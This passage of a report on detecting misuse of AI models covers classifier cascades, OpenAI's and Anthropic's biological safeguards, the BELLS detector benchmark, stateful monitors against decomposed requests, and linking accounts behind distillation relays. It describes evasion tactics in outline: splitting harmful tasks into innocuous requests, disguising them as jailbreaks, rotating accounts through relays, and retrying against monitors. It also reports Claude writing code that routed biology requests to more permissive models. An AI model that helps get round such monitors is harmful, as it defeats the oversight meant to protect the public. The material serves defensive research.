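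The example also assumes that the stronger model's false positive rate stays at 1% on the exchanges it receives, which is probably optimistic. The filter has removed the recipes and holiday plans, leaving harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones. If the rate on these were 10%, the stronger model would produce about 10,000 false alerts a day. That is still a tenth of what it would produce without the filter, but the service would need roughly 210 reviewers instead of 21. A provider needs to test the stronger model on filtered traffic to find the actual rate.

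### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI's cascade is the better documented of the two large examples. Its filter is a set of fast classifiers that check only whether the content is about biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, the exchange goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to decide where a reply falls in a written list of threats. It blocks replies in the high-risk categories. A student's homework question about viruses should therefore trigger the filter and then pass the second check.

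The block is automatic because no person could read an exchange quickly enough to decide while the user waits. The automated and human reviews that may follow cover whole accounts that have reached a set level of risk.

OpenAI deliberately makes the monitor stricter than the models. It trains GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to refuse some biological requests, and the monitor blocks further dual-use help that the models might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can apply for looser settings. OpenAI trains the models' refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

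OpenAI measured the 94.8% recall for biology on a deliberately difficult test set. The set combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, and invented examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared. Experts checked the cases. The difficulty of the set means it probably understates recall on ordinary misuse. But OpenAI had already noticed the real cases in it, and recall on misuse that nobody noticed could be much lower. In a smaller test, outside testers attempted six tasks connected with novel biological threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts.

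OpenAI's table for the monitor contains no false positive rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many harmless biologists the monitor blocks for each real threat. The missing rate also makes the 94.8% recall hard to interpret, because a monitor can reach any recall by flagging enough exchanges.

An outside test fills part of this gap. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a set of prompts called BioTIER, which includes some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. OpenAI reports these results for its safeguarded models:

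| BioTIER result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The newer model refuses many more of the dangerous requests, but its error rate on the harmless ones has risen from about 1% to almost 5%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives refusal rates above 90% for the best models on the dangerous prompts. These percentages include the model's own refusals, the monitor's blocks, and "soft" refusals, in which a panel of models judged that the reply did not answer the question. They are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 94.8%, because SecureBio chose the prompts and decided which of them deserved refusal, and its standard may differ from OpenAI's policy. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also noted that the replies that got through varied considerably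 in risk.

OpenAI says it worries less about one missed reply because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. But misses are not independent, because a phrasing that escapes once will often escape again. If they were independent and each harmful exchange had a 5.2% chance of escaping, five in a row would escape less than once in a million attempts. Since they are not, good average recall is compatible with a few users getting everything they ask for.

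### Anthropic's biological safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards for all topics combined triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This figure is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct flags and one session can contain many exchanges. The August revision then reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

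If the new classifier still catches everything harmful that the old one caught, then at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic no longer thinks worth blocking. Anthropic has not published recall for either version, so these figures don't show whether the new classifier misses harmful requests that the old one caught.

Professional users benefited less from the revision than patients and students did. Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later versions have kept the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms, Fable with strong biology safeguards and Mythos with vetted access.

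Strict screening of the best models can also push determined users towards weaker ones, even without a formal fallback. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. All of them went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among its weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. By Anthropic's own assessment, the help was mostly clerical. If that is right, the screening considerably reduced the harm but did not stop the project.

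### General models against specialised detectors

Companies that build applications on someone else's model often buy or download a ready-made detector. CeSIA tested several of these with a benchmark called BELLS and concluded that simply asking a general language model whether a request is harmful works better.

BELLS varies how harmful a request is and whether it comes plainly or inside a jailbreak. Its 990 plain prompts are divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and cover 11 kinds of harm, from fraud to biological weapons. The researchers used three families of jailbreak to make more than 5,000 disguised versions. This design can distinguish a detector that identifies what is being requested from one that only identifies the jailbreak.

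CeSIA compared five specialised products, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Prompt Guard and NeMo, with general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. It instructed the general models to "Classify the following prompt as harmful or benign". Most of the testing took place in January and February 2025.

The BELLS score weighs detection and false alarms equally:

score = 0.25 × recall on disguised harmful prompts + 0.25 × recall on plain harmful prompts + 0.5 × (1 − false positive rate on plain harmless prompts)

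A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything.

The general models did better than the specialised products in this respect. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Some products flagged anything in a familiar jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and missed disguises that were not in their training data. NeMo, the best specialised product, works by giving instructions to a general model, in this case GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old. CeSIA also tested Llama Guard, Meta's content filter, but only on the plain prompts, where it did worse than every general model. No system caught more than 80% in every category of harm.

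CeSIA calls this a "bitter lesson", after the observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. A detector has to interpret a request correctly to classify it, and larger models do this better.

The evidence supports that claim for these products at that time, but less strongly for specialised detectors in general. Several of the products were designed to find jailbreaks, so they failed on plain questions partly because they were built for another job. CeSIA replies that a real misuse filter has to deal with both. More importantly, CeSIA could not test the systems that frontier developers run on their own services. The distinction between specialised detectors and language models is less clear for those systems, since OpenAI's safety reasoner and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are specially trained language models.

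The BELLS score also counts false positives only on plain, clearly harmless prompts. It excludes borderline prompts and harmless requests in jailbreak form, where false alarms are most likely. A general model that treats every mention of a pathogen as suspicious could score well on BELLS and still be too frustrating for biologists to use.

A separate check may be worth running even when the checking model is no better than the chatbot. CeSIA compared models' verdicts on whether prompts were harmful with their responses to the same prompts. The two disagreed on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. Sometimes a model refused a request it had classed as harmless, but often it answered one it had classed as harmful, so screening with the same model could catch requests that it would otherwise answer. CeSIA also had three models vote, which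 raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the gain was a handful of cases.

The obvious objection to having a model check its own traffic is that it roughly doubles the computing and makes users wait longer. CeSIA answers that modern models are fairly inexpensive, that faster hardware can reduce the delay, and that robustness should come first in critical applications. That is a reasonable answer for a company with one sensitive application. For a provider with millions of users, the total cost matters more than the price per question, and most of it would go on checking harmless conversations. A smaller checking model that costs a tenth as much to run would add only about 10%. A cascade reduces the cost further, because the general model reads only what a cheap filter flags as suspicious. However, the filter may have the same superficial understanding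 that BELLS exposed, and the general model never checks what the filter misses.

### When the text does not settle the matter

Better models and more computing power can reduce the mistakes described so far, but they cannot help when a harmless user and a harmful one would send the same text.

A classifier that scores each exchange separately gives identical texts identical scores. Suppose 1,000 researchers ask the same question about a toxin, and one of them intends to make a weapon. The provider can either answer all of them or block all of them, including the 999 with no such intent. Better training data cannot solve this problem, because nothing in the text identifies the researcher who intends to make a weapon.

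The venom and toxin researchers in Anthropic's misuse report come close to this situation. One used Claude to compile an atlas of venom peptides (small proteins) from many kinds of animals, then to build a system that generated improved versions. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas included paralysing toxins as well as pain-relieving ones, and the system could in principle have optimised either. Some of the harmful compounds it could produce derive from export-controlled toxins.

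The other used similar methods to redesign a range of toxins, again mostly for therapeutic purposes. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus.

Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this through because it is meant to keep novices from getting the information they would need to make known biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. These researchers were experts working on new compounds, so their work fell outside that purpose. There are many medical reasons not to block such work. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

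The cases were worrying mostly because of their context. The venom researcher's work belonged to a state-supported programme in a country where international compliance assessments had noted concerns about this class of toxins and the use of AI to develop weapons from them. Even the other researcher's request for vague progress reports is ambiguous, because scientists may hide unpublished work from competitors. Anthropic did not have to determine what either researcher intended, because it could ban both for using Claude from regions it does not serve.

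A third case shows how fine the distinctions can be. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The project aimed to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system, and to confirm that deleting one of them made it less dangerous. Given that explicit aim, the classifier did not block the work. But someone who knows which gene to delete to weaken a virus also knows which gene to preserve or transfer to make one stronger.

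Screening works much better when the content would be dangerous no matter who had it. In May 2026 the classifier blocked a grant application for research intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute, but the classifier could block the application without that information. Openly malicious requests are also easier to catch. Anthropic points out that they tend to come from less sophisticated people, and the classifier is aimed at novices.

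When work is ambiguous, a provider has to choose between the risk of blocking legitimate research and the risk of allowing misuse. The classifier in the toxin cases erred towards allowing scientific work. Fable 5's classifier is more cautious and would have sent toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, whoever made them. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both permit the benefits and prevent the harm, and that providers should offer the most powerful biological capabilities only to vetted users.

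Asking users about their purpose would not always reveal misuse either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If they had had a chatbot, they could have described their intentions to it honestly while helping to build a weapon.

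## Following one account over time

When one exchange does not show whether a user is misusing the model, the user's other requests may help. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from January 2025, when an attacker detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. It was reportedly the first incident in the United States in which someone used ChatGPT to help build such a device. The attacker's reported questions were about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to make a bomb.

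Sport shooters and people planning a party ask the same questions. The three questions are more suspicious together than separately, but someone planning a weekend at a shooting range might also ask all three, so monitoring that covered all of them would still have produced only weak evidence.

Brown and colleagues also mention fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Honest applicants want help with cover letters and interview questions too, so no single request reveals the fraud.

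Both are examples of decomposition, where a task is split into requests that each look harmless. A user may do this to avoid attention, but any long project also breaks down into smaller questions without anyone intending to hide it. Refusals are a poor defence in either case. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 directly answered about 1% of a set of harmful questions but 48% of the milder questions derived from them.

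### How weak evidence adds up

A stateful monitor remembers earlier requests when it judges a new one. This helps because several weak signs can amount to a strong one. Let r be the number of times more likely a malicious user is than a harmless one to send a particular request. If the requests are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of misuse after n requests = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious and that r is 3 for each of ten requests. After the first request, the chance that the account is malicious is about 0.003%. After all ten, it is about 37%, because together they multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049.

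Requests from one account are rarely independent. A toxicologist who asks one question about toxins will probably ask dozens, so the tenth adds almost no evidence about their intentions. A stateful monitor therefore has to look for combinations of requests that an ordinary profession or hobby doesn't explain, rather than just count alarming ones.

### Judging decomposed requests one at a time

To test monitors on this problem, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a provider would really want to stop. An existing benchmark of hazardous knowledge, WMDP, was unsuitable because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions into several thousand more dangerous ones, and then applied three filters:

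1. Several capable models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which served as a sign that it was correct. This left 4,042 questions.
2. A safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
3. Weaker models without safeguards had to get the answer wrong in at least four of five runs, since a question they could answer would give an attacker no reason to use a better model. After the team removed near-duplicates, 50 biology questions remained.

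A language model then split both these questions and the original WMDP questions into smaller ones. Brown and colleagues labelled each smaller question harmful if it came from a dangerous question and harmless if it came from WMDP.

These labels are based on where a request came from, which is not always clear from its content. Some of the "harmful" requests may be ordinary textbook questions that no classifier could recognise as part of anything harmful, so an AUC close to 1 was probably not achievable. The harmless requests were also harder to distinguish from the harmful ones than everyday traffic would be, because they too came from a test of hazardous knowledge.

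The team first had Meta's Llama Guard judge each request separately:

| AUC on single requests | Decomposed requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.89 |

On decomposed requests, the released version of the classifier did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped considerably, but the conditions favoured the defender. The training examples were a fifth of the test's own requests, produced by the same model as the rest. A provider would seldom have training data that so closely matched the requests it needed to classify. Even then, the classifier rated a random harmless request as more harmful than a random harmful one about a quarter of the time.

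### Remembering the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of requests. Their stateful monitor works as follows:

1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores each request as it arrives.
2. For each user, the monitor keeps the 30 requests with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
3. A language model reads this set, ordered from most to least suspicious, looks for a pattern of misuse and labels the user harmful or harmless.
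4. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests.

The simulated users had between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the fine-tuned Llama Guard as the judge in step 3, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the much larger Llama-3-70B. The larger model was weaker on single requests, since it had no special training for them, but it was much better at recognising how the requests were related.

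The method needs little extra computing because the judge reruns only when a new request enters the set. If suspicion scores arrived in random order, that would happen for about 107 of a user's first 400 requests.

A simpler monitor would give the judge the user's 30 latest requests. This works when a large share of the user's requests are harmful, but on a busy account newer requests soon push the harmful ones out of the latest 30. If 10 of a user's 400 requests are harmful and spread evenly, the latest 30 would contain fewer than one of them on average. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 would put about three of the ten among the 30 most suspicious, and three related requests can reveal a purpose that one would not.

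The other 27 would be the user's most suspicious-looking harmless requests, and these cause false positives. If 1% of harmless requests look suspicious, someone who has sent 100 requests has about one of them in the set, while someone who has sent 3,000 has enough to fill it. The judge isn't given the user's total number of requests, so it may mistake a heavy user for a dangerous one. Including the total would be an obvious improvement.

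Harmless traffic on malicious accounts also raises false positives, though less directly. It makes those accounts look more like everyone else's, so the operator has to lower the threshold to keep catching them, and the lower threshold catches more innocent users. Brown and colleagues found that this happened with every classifier they tried. Their figures for a recall of 90% include these:

| Share of a malicious user's requests that are harmful | Precision, single requests | Precision, stateful monitor |
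|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The stateful monitor's precision hardly changes and is low throughout. It flags between four and seven harmless users for each malicious one. Precision would be even lower on a real service, where a smaller share of users is malicious.

The results in the bottom rows also look too good. If a user has at most 400 earlier requests and only one in 4,000 is harmful, most "malicious" users have sent nothing harmful, and a monitor could reach 90% recall only by flagging nearly everyone. Its precision would then equal the share of malicious users in the sample. Unless these tests used much longer histories, the rise in AUC is better evidence than these rows that remembering requests helps.

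All of this assumes that one person's requests arrive through one account. Detecting misuse spread over several accounts requires a different kind of monitor, such as the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which groups related requests from different users.

### Accumulating evidence within a conversation

Other researchers have studied the easier case where the whole task takes place in one conversation. The monitor then has all the relevant requests in order and can also read the replies.

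DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Chen, Joshi and colleagues released in 2025, contains harmful tasks for AI agents that were split into milder steps and then checked by people. The accompanying monitor rereads all of a user's requests each time a new one arrives and estimates how likely they are to serve a malicious purpose together. Pramod and colleagues used the dataset's 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences, typically seven requests long, in their own benchmark. A monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that read only the agent's current message. With false positives capped at 10%, reading the whole conversation raised recall from 78% to 96%.

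The score of 0.90 without memory is far above Llama Guard's score on single requests in the biology test. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. An agent that carries out a phishing campaign has to write the deceptive email and collect the passwords, and either step looks bad by itself. A series of factual questions about biology may never contain such a step.

The monitor that saw the full conversation had worse timing. Its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of harmful cases, compared with 33% for the monitor without memory. Most of its flags came too early, often on the user's message just before the first harmful step. Flagging that message is a minor error if the next step is harmful. But some flags came during preparation that did no direct harm and that a harmless user might also have done.

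*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect misuse at the right point in a conversation. Its monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the model's next reply before the user receives it, then judges whether that reply would complete the information needed to cause harm. As with single exchanges, the user's questions alone do not show how much the model helped.

The team built 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless ones used much of the same technical vocabulary. For each harmful conversation, an automated judge marked the first reply that made the information sufficient, and training rewarded TurnGate for blocking exactly there. Shen and colleagues compared it with DecomposedHarm's monitor, running on GPT-5.2:

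| Result on test conversations | TurnGate | DecomposedHarm's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked at the right reply | 41.4% | 29.2% |
| Harmful, blocked too early | 40.9% | 29.6% |
| Harmful, missed | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| Harmless, allowed to finish | 83.4% | 64.8% |

TurnGate did better on both kinds of conversation, although it runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters. But unlike its competitor, it had been trained on conversations produced in the same way as those in the test. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50% of harmful conversations, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity. A provider would therefore need training data for every kind of misuse it wanted to catch.

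Simulated attackers that could change their approach after a block succeeded 26% of the time with one round of attempts and almost 68% of the time with five rounds. Blocks had no lasting consequences in the test, but a provider that also followed the account could step in.

Blocking one in six harmless conversations would be intolerable on a general service, though these conversations were chosen to be difficult. One was about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. TurnGate let it finish, but three other monitors each blocked it at a different point. DecomposedHarm's monitor blocked it at the second question, apparently because the subject kept coming up. Accumulated evidence can mislead in this way whenever someone has a sustained, legitimate interest in an unpleasant subject.

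### Long histories

An account's history can be much longer than any of these conversations, and giving a model more to read can make its judgment worse. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors*, using records of an AI agent making bank transfers for a user. The monitors looked for misconduct by the agent, such as sending money to the wrong person or splitting a forbidden payment into smaller ones, but a monitor of human users similarly has to find scattered evidence. The researchers added irrelevant emails and file searches to the records, lengthening some to more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments), and had seven Claude models score them for suspicion from 1 to 5.

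A useful monitor gives malicious records higher scores than harmless ones. In the longest records, the average difference between the two fell to about zero because the monitors also gave harmless records high scores, sometimes higher than those they gave malicious ones.

Yang and colleagues restored the difference to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation by dividing the work between two models. One read the full record and extracted a ledger of relevant facts, such as who was paid and how much, without judging them. The other read only the ledger and gave the score. This also solved a problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had refused to judge records with split payments in at least 80% of cases because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

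The extracting model had separate instructions on which facts to collect for each kind of violation. If nobody has foreseen a kind of misuse, a ledger may leave out the fact that matters, as layers of summaries can. The second model also sometimes missed a suspicious pattern in the payments because the ledger described them in neutral terms. The weakest of the seven models gained little on the harder tasks.

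These results support Brown and colleagues' decision to show the judge 30 requests instead of a whole history. A monitor could also combine the two methods, keeping a ledger of what the user seems to be working on and a short list of original requests for a reviewer to check.

### What the operator has to decide

The experiments don't settle how long a monitor should keep a user's requests. Brown and colleagues' monitor has no time limit, and a request leaves the set only when a more suspicious one displaces it. One alarming question from someone who rarely uses the service could therefore stay in the set indefinitely. A provider that deletes unflagged text after 30 days could not run this monitor over a longer period. It could instead keep only scores or ledger entries, which reveal less about the user. But nobody could then check an entry against the original request, so the user would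 have difficulty disputing a wrong one.

Old suspicion can also fade gradually. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a defence for conversations, THRD, whose risk score declines with time. Applied to an account, a simple version would be:

suspicion now = earlier suspicion × 2^(−days passed / half-life) + score of the new request

Suppose a customer's ordinary work produces one mildly suspicious request a month, with a score of 1. If scores never faded, the customer's total would reach 60 after five years, six times that of a new user who sent ten such requests in a day. If each score halves every 30 days, the customer's total stays below 2, while the new user's reaches almost 10. Fading therefore keeps the totals of long-standing customers low, but it does the same for someone who works slowly on a harmful project. A compromise is to let weak signs fade within weeks and keep serious ones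 for longer.

Taking an average instead of a total would also stop long-standing customers from looking more suspicious over time. But an average hides a few dangerous requests among many harmless ones, and *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that found averaging inherently insufficient even within one conversation. Whichever rule an operator uses, requests that a human reviewer has cleared should stop counting, because they could otherwise trigger a new flag whenever the set changes.

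Requests that the model refused are harder to classify. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step, and on most models the monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because no harm followed. That makes sense for deciding whether to interrupt the agent, but a refused request is still evidence of what the user is trying to do, and repeated attempts to get round a refusal are stronger evidence. A single refusal should count for little, since models also refuse harmless people.

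A shared account's history mixes the requests of several people. A hospital's account might contain a toxicologist's questions about poisons, a pharmacist's about drug synthesis and a security engineer's about breaking into medical devices. If a monitor treated them as one person, their requests would form an alarming combination that nobody intended. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that merging unrelated people's requests causes false blocks, but misuse can pass when one person's requests are split into separate histories.

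The best solution is for the business that holds the account to attach a consistent pseudonym to each person's requests, so that the provider can tell users apart without learning their names. This works only if the business is honest and knows who its users are. If it can't or won't do this, the provider can add up evidence within each conversation, which is more likely to come from one person, and set a higher threshold for flagging the account as a whole. The provider also has to limit what a flag does. Brown and colleagues' monitor denies all further requests from a flagged user, which on the hospital's account would cut off every doctor because of one colleague's questions.

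## Linking accounts controlled by the same actor

An account's history is a good guide to its user only if one person or organisation uses the account and has no others. People who expect a ban often have many accounts, and one actor may hold thousands, each with too little activity to look suspicious. An account may also belong to a relay, which is a reseller or proxy service that passes many people's requests to a model through its own accounts. The history of such an account mixes requests from unrelated people.

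A large relay presents both problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed one client's traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Most of the published evidence on linked accounts concerns distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects when competitors secretly do it with Claude, partly because the copy is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object. These secret campaigns are the best-documented examples of one organisation operating through thousands of accounts.

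### What gives linked accounts away

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It had compared the accounts' IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

The text of requests can also link accounts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of this one tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

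Identifying who controls a group of accounts takes further evidence. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

None of these signals is conclusive alone. Students in a hall of residence share an internet address, colleagues share a company card, and thousands of people copy the same popular prompt. Chance matches are also common on a large service, because 10 million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. A signal that matches by chance in one pair in a million would wrongly link 50 million pairs. Requiring two such signals would reduce this to about 50 if the matches were independent, but they often aren't, since colleagues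 may share both a network and a card.

If a provider treats all connected accounts as one group, a single wrong link between a large group of abusive accounts and a large group of innocent ones merges them, and banning the merged group would also ban all the innocent accounts.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic described larger campaigns in its September report on misuse:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
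|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba but would have missed Moonshot. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly and the accounts carried nothing else, each sent fewer than six a day, about as many as an ordinary user.

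One of Moonshot's customers supplied data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thinks this customer probably had ties to the Chinese military. Anthropic could ban the accounts that delivered the request, but the person who wrote it had no Anthropic account.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several organisations buy access from the same relays. Even correctly linked accounts may therefore serve more than one actor.

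Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning relay accounts one by one, because a single ban does little to a relay that has replacements ready. If the provider knows which organisation is behind the traffic, it can act against all the accounts it has linked to that organisation and look for the same patterns in new ones. But the activity may continue while the provider works out who is responsible, and a mistaken attribution affects far more people than a mistaken ban on one account. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names.

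### The virologists' relay

The chikungunya grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 led investigators to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent their requests through US infrastructure and a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content from Anthropic.

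The platform's developers were easier to investigate than its users because they also used Claude to build the platform, through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel. In those conversations, they described academic researchers as customers who minded being blocked. They had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, development had resumed using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

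The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Work on chikungunya also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that emphasised the functions the virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

The ban therefore disrupted the platform briefly. The classifier had a more lasting effect because the operator gave up sending Claude the most sensitive requests. That protected Anthropic's models, but the researchers may have received similar help elsewhere.

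In another relay, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared a single account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The operator logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. One customer completed the smallpox-family grant application described earlier in about an hour. A monitor that assessed the account as a whole would have had to pick out that customer's requests from everyone else's.

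### What happens when accounts cannot be linked

The campaigns Anthropic found were large and left many traces, but a person who needs only a handful of answers might collect them through a few accounts with nothing visible in common. Sun and colleagues study how well any monitor could do in that situation.

In their model, the service sees linkable groups, which are sets of requests that it can connect through accounts, timing or other data. But it needs to know the access coalitions, which are the parties who can combine answers. One coalition may use many groups, and one group, such as a relay's account, may serve several coalitions.

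Suppose a harmful task requires answers A, B and C, and three apparently unrelated accounts each ask for one. The accounts may belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The service's records are identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies only on those records must treat the harmless case and the harmful one the same way, however well it analyzes the requests.

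Sun and colleagues then ask how much protection a provider can buy by blocking some harmless users. They imagine an ideal monitor with the full request history, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request would provide. It decides whether to allow or block each request before releasing the answer. If harmless and malicious requests for the same thing are indistinguishable, and the attacker gets one attempt at each, then:

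lowest possible attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B / D)

B is how many harmless requests for the relevant information the monitor blocks on average. D is the number of harmless requests for the least requested piece of a harmful task, added up over all the tasks the provider wants to prevent.

Suppose, for example, that a harmful task needs three pieces of information, which 10, 20 and 50 harmless users also request. The provider can stop the attack while blocking the fewest harmless users by refusing everyone who asks for the first piece, which blocks 10. If it will block only five on average, it can refuse these requests half the time, and the attack succeeds the other half. Stopping an attack therefore affects the fewest harmless users when the task has at least one step that few other people need help with.

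How well this works also depends on how the harmless requests are grouped. If they come mostly from established accounts, such as a hospital laboratory that asks about the same technique every week, the monitor can allow regular users and block newcomers. In Sun and colleagues' data, an ideal monitor could stop all single-attempt attacks this way while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same information. If every harmless user also arrived through a new account, it would have to block 17.5% of those requests. Across random groupings between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80% when the monitor blocked 1% of the harmless requests.

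Retries make the defender's position worse. Even with the recognisable groups, the success rate at the 1% limit rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Part of this rise occurs because harmless users also retry, and each of their blocked retries counts towards the 1%. If each harmless user who never gets an answer is instead counted only once, the ideal monitor's limit no longer depends on the number of attempts.

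There is a further problem for monitors that sometimes let a needed request through. If each piece has a chance r of getting through on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who needs k pieces and can try R times for each succeeds with probability:

(1 − (1 − r)^R)^k

With four pieces and r at 50%, this is about 6% for one attempt and 88% for five. The attacker also learns from each decision, but the monitor does not find out whether it blocked an attacker or a harmless user. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who learned only from these decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

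### The test on 91 tasks

To test these results, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 artificial cyberattack programming tasks, which they ran only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, a commercial service answered every separate piece, and the answers worked when put together.

Of the tasks that passed, 91 had at least ten harmless requests matching each piece. Together, these tasks had 365 pieces and 11,393 matched harmless requests. Each harmless request produced code that passed the same tests as the attacker's code. The team added 1.5 million ordinary requests as background traffic. An acceptable monitor could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the background traffic.

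The ten policies they compared included a baseline with no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and one with perfect knowledge of what each request would provide. Several were adaptations of published designs, such as DecomposedHarm's monitor. The headline comparison used 21 of the 91 tasks, and a further 23 came from families that the monitors had not encountered in training. With one attempt per piece, the results included these:

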